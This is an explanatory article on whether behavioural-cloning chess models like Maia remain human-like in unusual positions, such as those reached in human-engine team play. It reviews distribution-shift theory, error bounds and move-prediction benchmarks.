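# Do Human-Imitating Models Stay Human-Like in Positions People Rarely Reach?

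## What a human-imitating model learns, and from which positions

A human-imitating model is a computer model that learns from many records of what people did to predict what a person would do in a given situation. Chess suits this work well because records of hundreds of millions of online games include every move, every clock reading and both players' ratings. Once such a model predicts people well enough, researchers can use it as a human proxy, a substitute for people in training or evaluating another system.

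In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied "centaurs", teams of a person and a chess program, with a human-imitating model in place of the person. Centaurs consistently took first place in a series of freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, ahead of people alone and programs alone. The model was Maia, which learned from human games, in a version meant to play like people rated 1900 (strong, but short of master). It was paired with Leela, an engine that learned chess without any human games, in versions that ranged from about Maia's strength to far beyond it. The pair played as one side against a third program, Stockfish. On every turn, Maia and Leela each proposed their best move, and a "manager" chose between them when they disagreed.

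The experiment depends on Maia being a reasonable stand-in for a person. Shoresh and Loewenstein themselves noted that team play may lead Maia into positions unlike those in its training games. This leaves open whether a 1900-rated person would choose the same moves as Maia in those positions.

### Copying moves

The technique behind Maia is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. A position goes in and a probability for each possible move comes out. During training the model receives a position from a real game, and the training program compares the model's probabilities with the move that the person played. The penalty, known as cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on that move, summed over all the examples:

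L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Here sᵢ is a position, aᵢ is the person's move in it, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. If the model gave the person's move a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69; at 5% it is 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty. The formula does not account for whether a move helps win, so a blunder that most people make counts as the right answer.

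Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that if k players supply the moves in equal shares, the best possible clone, trained with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, gives each move the mean of the k players' probabilities for it. The clone therefore predicts what a player drawn at random from the group would play, rather than copying any one player. The derivation assumes that every position has some chance of appearing in training, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is no longer realistic in chess after about move 15.

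### Maia and Leela

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games on Lichess, a free chess server where the average rating is about 1500. Both players in a game came from the same band. The researchers left out the fastest formats and any moves made with under 30 seconds left, when many people play almost at random. Maia plays the legal move that its network rates most probable. It does no search, so it doesn't play out possible continuations before deciding. Search makes engines stronger, but adding some to Maia made its predictions of human moves worse.

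Leela has a similar network design but trains on games it plays against itself instead of human games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. A network starts with random parameters and guides a tree search, which plays games against itself. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Full versions of Leela, with search, have recently beaten Stockfish in elite computer tournaments.

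Monroe and colleagues also trained Maia-3, the newest Maia. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a different chess system, calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Maia-3 is a single network that takes as inputs both players' ratings and the seven preceding positions. The earlier positions help it predict the next move because people follow plans. In a team game, those positions would reflect the engine's moves as well as the clone's, so the evidence about the player's plan would come from two sources.

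### New positions and unusual ones

Within the rules, the players determine which positions come up. A position distribution describes how often each kind of position occurs with a given set of players. Maia-1900's training distribution comes from games between people rated about 1900. In team use, where the clone shares control of one side with another agent, Leela makes some of the moves on Maia's side and Stockfish plays the other side. The difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called distribution shift.

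The training loss has one term for each time a person reached a position in the data, so common positions contribute many terms and positions that nobody reached contribute none. The model's behavior in those unreached positions depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A clone can still predict human moves in positions it hasn't seen, which include nearly all the positions it meets in the middle of a chess game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg remark that positions "usually occur once, and then never again". When they kept only the positions that had come up at least ten times for a side experiment, almost everything left was openings and endings. Yet Maia predicts the exact move the person played about half the time in games it never trained on, and most of the middlegame positions in those games are new to it.

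So it is normal for an exact position to be new. A middlegame with a rook one square away from its usual place may never have occurred before, yet the training games contain thousands of similar positions. A position is off-distribution when positions of its kind are rare or absent in those games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, picked out blatant examples, such as boards with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than half a percent of about 528 million positions from Lichess games.

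Team play with an engine would more often produce less conspicuous positions, with an ordinary set of pieces in an arrangement that no 1900-rated player would have steered towards. The engine might, for example, have given up a pawn fifteen moves earlier for pressure that few amateurs would notice. Researchers partly decide which positions count as unusual, because a position can be common when classified by material but almost unknown when classified by pawn structure, or the reverse.

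### Legal, strong and human-like

A model in a strange position can play legally, play well, or choose as people would, and success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Legal play seems to hold up best. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, another model that imitates Lichess players, and tested it on games made of random legal moves, which look very different from games people play. Allie's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when its king was in check. This test doesn't measure whether people would have picked the same moves, since no people had played those positions.

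Strength is more fragile. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports on a network that plays ordinary blitz chess on Lichess at a rating of 2054. In Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, it managed 1539 against other bots, and the paper puts the drop down to distribution shift. (The two variants have separate rating pools, so the 500-point gap is only a rough measure.)

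Mészáros and colleagues measured legality and strength together. They trained a network to copy the moves that Stockfish picked, removed the odd boards described above from its training data, and then tested it on them:

| Test positions | Top move is legal | Top move is Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than the starting set has | 97.2% | 30.5% |
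| Shuffled starting positions (Fischer random) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still mostly followed the rules, but its agreement with Stockfish fell by nearly half on the boards with extra pieces and by more than half on the other two sets. Some of this fall is harmless, since an opening position often has many decent moves, and 88.8% of the network's moves in the shuffled starting positions were among Stockfish's ten best. A basic difference from Maia's case is that this network copies Stockfish, so imitating well and playing well amount to the same thing.

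An engine can play at an amateur's level without playing an amateur's moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search, which is how chess sites commonly make engines beatable. The weakened versions still matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones. People presumably also play worse in unfamiliar positions, so a model that gets weaker there may still be imitating them closely, while one that stays strong may no longer resemble them. The strength results above therefore can't show whether Maia stays human-like in those positions.

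### Matching the spread of choices

Human likeness, in the sense that matters for a proxy, is how closely a model's choice probabilities match those of the people it imitates, in the same position. Suppose that 60% of 1900-rated players in some position choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. One simple measure of the mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives the share of probability that the model has put on the wrong moves. Here are three imaginary models facing that position:

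| Model's probabilities for A / B / C | Misplaced probability | Top move matches the person | Average probability on the person's move | Geometric mean of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0% | 60% | 46% | 0.41 |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 20% | 60% | 37% | 0.37 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the person played, doesn't distinguish the three models. The average probability on the person's move, which *UniMaia* (2026) calls expected accuracy, is worse because it ranks the model that only plays A above the perfect copy. The geometric mean of these probabilities ranks the models correctly. *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) uses it for Go under the name "likelihood", and it carries the same information as the cross-entropy loss.

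Real game records usually don't show the 60/30/10 split. A position that occurs once yields one move by one person, and Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) notes that even the same person might choose differently if they saw it again. Researchers can pool results over many positions or show one position to many people.

### Playing the top move

The 100/0/0 row describes how people commonly run Maia. According to CSSLab's *maia-chess* code repository, the models "play the same move every time", and the Lichess bots that use them rely on separate opening books. Shoresh and Loewenstein's team also used only Maia's best move.

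Even if Maia's probabilities were perfect everywhere, top-move play would still produce A every time in the example position, where four people in ten play something else. Over ten positions with the same split, a person would play the most popular move every time with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the choices were independent. A top-move player always does this, so its games can drift away from those individual people play even without an engine partner.

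A human-imitating model can also play better than the people it learned from. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compare a game against Maia 1100 to a game against "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training one model on players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300. When the models almost always played their top move, both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, gained no such lead over those players, perhaps because their choices varied less and a vote among them had fewer errors to remove.

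One remedy is to sample from the model's probabilities, playing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, but this can make it play much worse. Hsueh and Ikeda tested both methods with a Go network that had learned from human games, setting it to the level of each of three opposing programs in turn. The network won between 82% and 98% of its games when it played the top move, and between 24% and 39% when it sampled. Hsueh and Ikeda suspect that the network's probabilities are imperfect, and that sampling will eventually produce a terrible move, which can be enough to lose the game.

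They got close to even results by raising each probability to a power between 1.05 and 1.2, then rescaling. These runs also favoured moves near the opponent's last stone, as human players do. In the chess example, a power of 1.2 turns 60/30/10 into roughly 64/28/8. If the original probabilities were right, the adjusted ones are slightly wrong, so this compromise can produce the correct strength but make play somewhat less human-like.

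If Maia's moves look unlike a person's, a team like Shoresh and Loewenstein's has two possible explanations. Maia's probabilities may differ from people's in unusual positions, or they may match people's but be hidden by the rule of always playing the most probable move. Only comparing the full probabilities with people's choices in the same positions can distinguish the two.

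## Theory: why a clone can drift in unfamiliar positions

The loss that training reduces and the error that matters in team use are both averages over positions, but over different ones. Let e(s) be the clone's error in position s, meaning its misplaced probability there, from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1 (no overlap with people's choices). Let p_human(s) be how often s comes up in human games, and p_team(s) how often it comes up in team games. Then:

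Human-position error = Σₛ p_human(s) · e(s)

Team error = Σₛ p_team(s) · e(s)

Training minimises cross-entropy, not e(s), but cross-entropy is also averaged over human positions. With enough data, that average equals the unpredictability of people's own choices, which no model can remove, plus a penalty for every departure from their probabilities. The average doesn't include team positions. A researcher who uses the clone as a human proxy needs its error on team positions to be small, but has measured only its error on human positions.

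### How far apart the two averages can be

Multiplying and dividing each term of the team error by p_human(s) connects the two:

Team error = Σₛ p_human(s) · [p_team(s) / p_human(s)] · e(s) ≤ C × human-position error

Here C is the largest value of the ratio in square brackets across all positions. If no position comes up more than three times as often in team games as in human games, the team error is at most three times the human-position error.

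If the team reaches a position that never occurs in human games, the ratio's denominator is zero, so C is infinite and the bound sets no limit. This is correct, because the training loss doesn't constrain the clone's choices there.

The effect doesn't need an infinite ratio. Suppose one kind of position makes up 1% of human play and 20% of team play, and the clone handles it badly:

| | Share of human play | Share of team play | Clone's error |
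|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 99% | 80% | 0.05 |
| The unusual kind | 1% | 20% | 0.60 |

A test on human games gives an error of 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0555. In team use, the same clone has an error of 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.16, nearly three times as much. The human test result also barely changes with how well the clone copies people in unusual positions. If the clone copied them perfectly there, the test would give an error of 0.0495, and if it got them completely wrong, 0.0595. The team error would be 0.04 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

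The ratio for the unusual kind of position is 20, so the bound on the team error is 20 × 0.0555 = 1.11. This bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound is exact only when all the clone's error comes from the positions with the largest ratio.

The example also groups positions into kinds and assumes that the clone's error within a kind is the same however the players got there. Some grouping is unavoidable in chess because nearly every middlegame position is new. A ratio calculated from the records position by position would be infinite almost everywhere, even for a fresh batch of ordinary human games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation in games with several players, calls a closely related ratio intractable in general games. For chess, then, the bound explains where the risk comes from but doesn't quantify it.

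### The clone's own errors

The position distribution can shift even when the clone plays on its own against ordinary people, because in closed-loop play its moves help determine which positions it meets next. When the clone makes a move that people wouldn't make, the resulting position is a little rarer in the training games. Another error is then a little more likely, which can lead to a still rarer position.

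*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per move in positions the expert reaches. Over T moves, the chance of at least one error is at most Tε. In the worst case, every move after the first error is also wrong, giving at most T errors. The expected total is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε. For a 40-move game and a 1% error rate, this bound is 16 wrong moves. If one error didn't lead to others, the expected total would be 0.4.

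Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the model's last output becomes its next input. Their formula gives about 6.4 errors with the same numbers. Their remedy, DAgger, asks the expert what to do in the positions the learner reaches. A finite density ratio, C, can also help. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, show that when errors are mismatches with the expert, the total is at most the smaller of TCε and T²ε. Over 40 moves, the ratio therefore improves on the quadratic limit only if C is below 40.

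In chess, the relevant ε is how far the clone's move probabilities differ from people's, which single game records don't show. If ε instead counts every failure to predict the person's move, it is about 0.5 for Maia, and the quadratic bound allows 800 errors in 40 moves. Many of those prediction failures come from ordinary variety in people's choices.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss Maia uses. Their analysis looks at whole games instead of single moves. The probability of a game contains the product of the probabilities of the player's moves in it, so adding up the logarithmic loss over all the moves amounts to fitting the distribution of entire games. Suppose there are n recorded games and a finite set of M candidate models, one of which is exactly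 right. Then, with 95% probability,

H² ≤ 2 log(20M) / n

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's games and the expert's, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. The length of the game doesn't appear. If the clone's games as a whole look like the expert's games, the clone can't be spending much of its time in positions that the expert avoids.

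Several conditions come attached:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The model should share its parameters across all moves, as Maia does. With separate parameters for each move, the number of candidates grows with the length of the game.
- For results about payoffs, the total payoff must stay within a fixed range.

Imitation is harder when the expert chooses at random among several moves, as a population of chess players in effect does. The whole-game result still holds, but the gap in payoff shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If payoffs build up move by move, the number of games needed can again grow with the square of the game length.

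Foster and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. They gave the clone the same network design as the expert so that an exact match was possible. The clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a third test, where the model had to close brackets in the right order and the expert's rule became more complex as the sequences got longer.

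The exact-match condition is the one Maia may not meet. Its inputs leave out the clock and much else that affects a person's choice. One person's moves are also related across a game in a way that a model of the average player doesn't reproduce, even if its probabilities are right in every position. And McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg got slightly better predictions from a much larger network, so the Maia they released wasn't the closest possible match.

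The theory is less reassuring when no candidate is exactly right. Foster and colleagues give a standard case where the damage from the misfit grows with the length of the task, and another, with a stricter definition of misfit, where it doesn't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that learners could in principle avoid amplifying errors in this situation, but that there is a fundamental limit to how far computationally efficient algorithms can.

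Even if Maia met every condition, the guarantee would at best apply to games against the sort of people who appear in its training games. This is because it compares the clone with the expert in the same environment, and in chess the opponent is part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the quadratic bound to clones that copy every player at once, but that analysis also concerns the clones' own errors, whereas in team use much of the shift comes from the other players.

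### Moves by the partner and the opponent

A clone that made no errors in human positions could still end up outside them, because other players can take it there. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state game. In the first state, player 2 decides whether play moves to the second or the third. Experts always choose the second, so a clone of player 1 has no data on how to play the third, where the two players face a guessing game. An opponent who goes there can exploit the clone, even though going there would be a mistake against the real expert.

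More records of the same experts wouldn't help, since the experts never reach the third state. Freihaut and colleagues prove that the number of recorded games needed, in the worst case, grows at least in proportion to the largest density ratio that another player's deviations can produce. If that ratio is infinite, every method that learns only from fixed records fails on at least one game. They measure failure by how much an opponent can gain, not by how human-like the play is, but under either measure the records lack examples of what people do in the third state.

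A second bound shows how quickly other players can change the position distribution. Let D_t be the difference between the distributions of positions in human games and team games after t moves, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Both kinds of game start from the same position, so D₀ = 0. Let q_t be the same measure of difference between two sets of move probabilities, those of whoever moves next in the team game and those of a person in that seat, averaged over human positions. Now imagine a human game and a team game running side by side, matched so that they stay together as often as possible. A share D_t of the pairs has already separated. The next move separates at most a further share q_t, so:

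D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + q_t

Adding this up from the start gives D_t ≤ q₀ + q₁ + … + q_{t−1}. Since the error in any position lies between 0 and 1, moving a share D_t of the games to other positions can raise the average error by at most D_t. Therefore:

Team error after t moves ≤ human-position error after t moves + q₀ + q₁ + … + q_{t−1}

In the earlier example, 19% of play shifts from ordinary positions to unusual ones. This bound would then be 0.0555 + 0.19 = 0.2455, which is above the true error of 0.16 but much more useful than 1.11.

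Over a real game, however, the sum grows fast. If an engine's choices differ from a person's by 0.5, one engine move adds 0.5 to the bound and two add 1, which makes the bound uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. A more careful calculation multiplies the chances that the choices match instead of adding the chances that they differ. If the difference is at most 0.5 in every position, this gives a bound of 0.75 after two moves and 0.97 after five, so the bound still approaches 1, but more slowly.

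A difference of 0.5 is realistic. When a program always plays a single move, its difference from people in a position is one minus the share of people who would play that move. Its average difference is therefore one minus its move-matching accuracy. The figures that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report for 1900-rated players give:

| Program | Move-matching accuracy | Average difference per move |
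|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 0.59 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 0.54 |
| Maia-1900 | 52.9% | 0.47 |

The last row shows that a large bound is weak evidence that a clone has reached unfamiliar positions. By this measure, Maia playing its top move is almost as far from a person as Leela is. If every move differed by 0.47, the additive bound for a game between two copies of Maia would reach its maximum on the third move, when Maia would clearly still be in familiar positions. The measure counts a switch from one popular opening to another as a complete departure, even though the clone may predict human moves equally well in both.

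The two bounds are upper limits on the error, not forecasts of it. They show that a good result on human games doesn't guarantee a good result in team use. But the error need not rise if an engine steers play into positions that people also reach often, or into rare ones that the clone handles well.

### When the input includes earlier moves

For some versions of Maia, an ordinary position can still be an unusual input, because the network also reads the moves that led to it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that they gave the original Maia the previous 12 half-moves, six by each player, and that this raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) removed the history in *Maia-2*, which reads only the current board, whose turn it is, and the castling and en passant rights. They say that earlier models used six positions, and they call the effect of history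 on people's decisions "anecdotally small".

The original Maia and Maia-3 use history as input, but Maia-2 doesn't. Monroe and colleagues, who built Maia-3, describe both earlier models as having no history input. This conflicts with the original Maia's paper, which is the better authority on that model's inputs.

Monroe and colleagues also measured how much history is worth, by training a small version of Maia-3 with different amounts of it:

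| Earlier boards in the input | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The gain was largest for low-rated players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. New models in this field often differ by one or two points, so an improvement of 1.4 points is substantial and matters more than Tang and colleagues supposed.

In team games like Shoresh and Loewenstein's, Stockfish would have played four of the seven moves in Maia-3's history, and Leela or the clone would have played the other three. The original Maia's longer history would include six moves by Stockfish. A position might therefore resemble thousands of others even if the moves leading to it were unlike any sequence in the training games.

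Spencer and colleagues describe what can go wrong with such inputs. A self-driving model trained on human drivers may learn to rely on the previous action, which predicts the next one extremely well because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The model scores well on recorded drives, but on the road it brakes once by mistake, predicts more braking from its own action, and keeps braking. In chess, a run of precise moves in the training data usually indicates a strong player or a memorised line. After a few moves by Leela, the clone might therefore predict better or more purposeful play than a 1900-rated person would produce after taking over the position.

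That is a conjecture, and a human partner would also be continuing a plan that was partly someone else's. Ordinary game records don't show how people behave in that situation, so the clone has nothing to learn it from. Maia-2 avoids this problem but loses some accuracy. The problem can be measured in Maia-3, because Monroe and colleagues hid a random amount of the history in 5% of the training examples so that the network could work without it. Running the network on the same team positions with and without the history would show how far its choices depend on the engine's moves.

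### Reasons to expect little drift

The board, the side to move and a few facts about castling, en passant and repetition completely describe the state of a chess game. This gives a clone an advantage over a self-driving car, whose camera can miss a pedestrian behind a van. If people chose their moves from the board alone, and the clone had learned how they do it, it wouldn't matter whose moves had led to the position. The history experiment shows that people don't choose from the board alone, although the clone keeps most of its accuracy without the earlier moves.

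Unfamiliar positions consist largely of familiar parts. A knight that attacks a king and a rook at once is the same fork even if the pawns on the far side of the board look odd. When Monroe and colleagues examined the internals of an earlier version of Maia-3, they found many features that respond to forks, pins and similar patterns, most strongly on the squares involved. A network that builds its predictions from such patterns has a reasonable basis for predicting human moves in arrangements it hasn't seen. But when several patterns occur at once, it may still weigh them differently than a person would.

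Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) put this argument into mathematical form in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*. They replace the density ratio between positions with one between features, the properties by which the model describes a position. A position that never occurs in the data can share most of its features with positions that do, so the feature ratio can be small even when the position ratio is infinite. The features must still capture everything that matters for the choice, because a model whose only feature was the same for every position would have the lowest possible ratio but couldn't tell positions apart.

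In a race between two players on a 3×3 grid, two clones fitted their training data perfectly, but opponents could still exploit them. One treated every state as unrelated to the others, and the other used hand-made features based on similarities between states. A third clone, with features from a neural network, became practically unexploitable as its data grew. A good fit to the recorded games therefore doesn't show whether a model has the right features for positions outside them.

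The amount of training data also makes drift less likely. Each of the original Maia networks trained for 400,000 steps on 1,024 positions at a time, or about 410 million positions. A kind of position that makes up 1% of human play would supply about 4 million, so an error of 0.6 there, as in the worked example, would be surprising. Even a kind that occurs once in a million positions would supply about 400. The danger is in kinds at least that rare. If a team reached one of these in 20% of its positions, the ratio of that frequency to the human one would be 200,000, yet a clone that got it completely wrong would score only about a millionth lower on a test with human games.

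Shared structure doesn't always prevent a clone from failing, even on a small board. Viano and colleagues also trained clones to play Connect4, in which the first player can force a win, using the moves of a program that plays perfectly. As first player, the plain clone won none of its games against an opponent trained to beat it and 54% against the weakest opponent. A clone that had also seen the expert's replies to many kinds of deviation won 21% and 97%, respectively. These figures count wins, and one mistake may lose a forced win, which can depend on finding the only good move several times in a row. By contrast, a clone of a 1900-rated chess player can make mistakes as often as such players do and still be a good copy, provided it makes the mistakes they would make.

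## Prediction tests on recorded human games

The bounds in the previous section don't establish how large a clone's error is. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring move-matching accuracy on games held out of the training data.

### Scores on the Allie test set

When Zhang and colleagues built Allie, they assembled a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Later papers have reused it. Monroe and colleagues list these accuracies on it, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points:

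| Model | Year | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% | 92 million (nine networks) |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 2024 | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% | 79 million |

The models from 2020 to 2024 now serve mainly as baselines. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, reached 53.7% accuracy, ahead of both earlier Maia models.

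Maia-3 improved most at predicting the moves of very strong players, beating earlier models without search by up to 5 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy for weak and intermediate players is levelling off near 50%, because these players choose moves too inconsistently for any model to do much better.

The size of a lead also depends on the comparison. Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 beats the original Maia by almost 2 points on their own test, averaged over three rating groups, but they compared it with one Maia network at a time. Using the best of their three Maia networks for each group gives Maia an average of 52.4%, against 53.3% for Maia-2. On the Allie set, Maia-2's lead is only 0.4 points.

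Some researchers also report perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the moves people played, so lower is better. Tang and colleagues report 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for Maia 1900, which had the lowest perplexity of the three original networks. These correspond to geometric means of 0.25 and 0.21.

Accuracy and perplexity can rank models differently as matches for the same group of players. For players rated below 1600, Maia 1100 had higher accuracy than Maia 1900 (51.5% against 48.5%), but Maia 1900 had better perplexity (4.44 against 5.05). Tang and colleagues used different positions for the two measurements, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, the choice of measure could change which network a researcher picks to stand in for weaker players.

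### Where the test positions come from

Zhang and colleagues used 18,000 games from 2022, after thinning out the most common ratings so that each 100-point band had roughly the same number of games. They dropped each player's first five moves, because many people play openings from memory. (Monroe and colleagues give this as the first ten moves, but the original count is ten half-moves.) Like the original Maia's developers, they also dropped moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 49 positions per game.

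These filters remove easy and noisy positions, but every position that remains still comes from a game in which two people chose all the moves. A held-out game is new to the model, but it comes from the same website and the same sort of players as the training games. The score therefore estimates the clone's error on positions that arise in human games. The time filter may even make the set more ordinary, if people get into stranger positions when short of time.

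Monroe and colleagues later enlarged the set to 1,087,778 positions because it had too few games by very weak and very strong players. For example, only 205 positions came from games rated above 2850, which would have given a margin of error of over 7 points. They chose the extra games by rating, which broadened the range of players but didn't specifically target unusual positions.

### Other ratings, opponents and formats

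The mildest shift researchers have tested is a change in player rating. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg evaluated each original Maia network on moves by players from every rating band. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance from the band a network was trained on. Maia 1900 matched 52.9% of moves by 1900-rated players but only 46% of moves by 1100-rated players. That 46% still equalled the best result of any version of Leela or Stockfish on any band.

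Tang and colleagues found falls of a similar size:

| Players | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 1600 | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Rated 1600 to 1999 | 49.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Rated 2000 or above | 45.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Maia 1100's score fell 5.6 points from the weakest group to the strongest. Maia 1900's score did not fall for players above its training band, and its apparent increase there is within the margin of error because the strongest group supplied only 8,181 positions.

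These drops in accuracy are hard to apply to team games because the test changes both the players and the positions. Maia 1900 ought to be less accurate on 1100-rated players, who choose different moves even in the same position. A test relevant to a chess team would measure how well it predicts 1900-rated players when only the positions change.

Games between unequal opponents come closer to this, since a much stronger opponent can steer the game into positions the weaker player wouldn't have reached. The original Maia networks never trained on such games. Tang and colleagues oversampled them for Maia-2, whose training data include about 228,000 games between players rated above 2000 and players rated below 1100. They tested it on up to 100,000 positions for each pairing of rating bands, and it predicted moves better than Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 in almost every pairing.

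Most pairings in that test were within about 300 rating points, because larger gaps were too rare to measure reliably. A 300-point favourite should score about 85% under the standard rating formula, so such a game is far less one-sided than one between a full-strength engine and a 1900-rated person. Within the human range, stronger opposition doesn't seem to make people harder to predict. The model in *UniMaia* generally became more accurate on the Allie set as either player's rating rose, probably because stronger players choose moves more consistently.

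*UniMaia* also includes new scores for the older models on other kinds of games:

| Test games | Maia | Maia-2 | Allie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess blitz (the Allie set) | 50.4% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Lichess rapid | 50.9% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Lichess, general sample including openings | 48.0% | 44.5% | 53.9% |
| Over-the-board games, including openings | 48.6% | 49.6% | 55.7% |

The blitz scores differ by up to about a point from those of Monroe and colleagues, so it is safest to compare scores only within this table. Allie was trained on blitz games, but it scored less than half a point lower on rapid games, where players have more time. All three models scored higher on over-the-board games than on the general Lichess sample, although they were trained on online games.

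Higher accuracy on over-the-board games doesn't mean the models copied those players more faithfully. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model's accuracy rises when the best move is much better than the second best, as when a player must recapture a piece. A set of games with more obvious moves, or with stronger and more consistent players, can therefore produce a higher score even if the model has become a worse copy. Games with fewer obvious moves, or with weaker and less consistent players, can likewise lower the score even if the model copies people no worse than before, so a fall in accuracy on new positions doesn't prove that the model has become less human-like.

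### Consistency from one rating to the next

Researchers can also test whether a model's predictions change sensibly with the rating it is imitating. Tang and colleagues call a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating. The original Maia networks met this standard in about 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%. The 1% result suggests that the original networks, which were trained separately, differ partly by accident. A model needn't reach 100% to be human-like, since people may not improve steadily in every position.

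In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, original Maia networks trained on players 200 rating points apart chose different top moves in 21% to 23% of positions. In Maia-2, changing the player's rating across the whole range altered at most 22% of the predicted moves, and changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6%. The tests used different positions, but a 200-point gap between the original networks changed about as many moves as the whole rating range did in Maia-2. When an experiment uses Maia 1900 alone, some of its moves may therefore reflect quirks of that network rather than habits of 1900-rated players.

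Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked at what happens inside Maia-2 when it imitates weaker players. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every rating, so Maia-2 still represents a threat when it imitates a player who overlooks it.

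The researchers next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into move probabilities. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts to predict the best move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A layer trained using only the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at those ratings. The rest of the network therefore already contained the information needed for much stronger play.

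This suggests one way a clone could stop resembling people. To imitate weak play, it relies on a way of using information that could also support strong play, and it learned to do this from ordinary positions. If it stopped using the information that way in an unusual position, it might play better than the people it represents. Jiao and colleagues didn't test this. They selected positions where the rating setting changes the move, and the extra training pushed the model towards better moves.

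*UniMaia* reports a related failure in which the model partly reverted to stronger play when asked for ratings far below those in its training games. The model is built around a frozen Leela network, which probably explains why it erred toward stronger play, and Maia-2 contains no such engine. The test also varied the requested rating, not the kind of position.

### Puzzles, Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues tested a network trained to copy Stockfish's moves in positions from Lichess games, using positions much further from its training data. Besides the unusual boards described earlier, they gave it 2,000 puzzles, half of them with similarly unfamiliar sets of pieces.

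The network did nearly as well on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones. It picked Stockfish's first choice in 67.7% of unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 70.5% of ordinary ones, and solved 54.7% from start to finish, compared with 58.8%. Its agreement with Stockfish dropped much more on unfamiliar boards from ordinary games, to about 30%. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a Lichess puzzle normally has only one good move at each step, which makes it easier for the network to agree with Stockfish.

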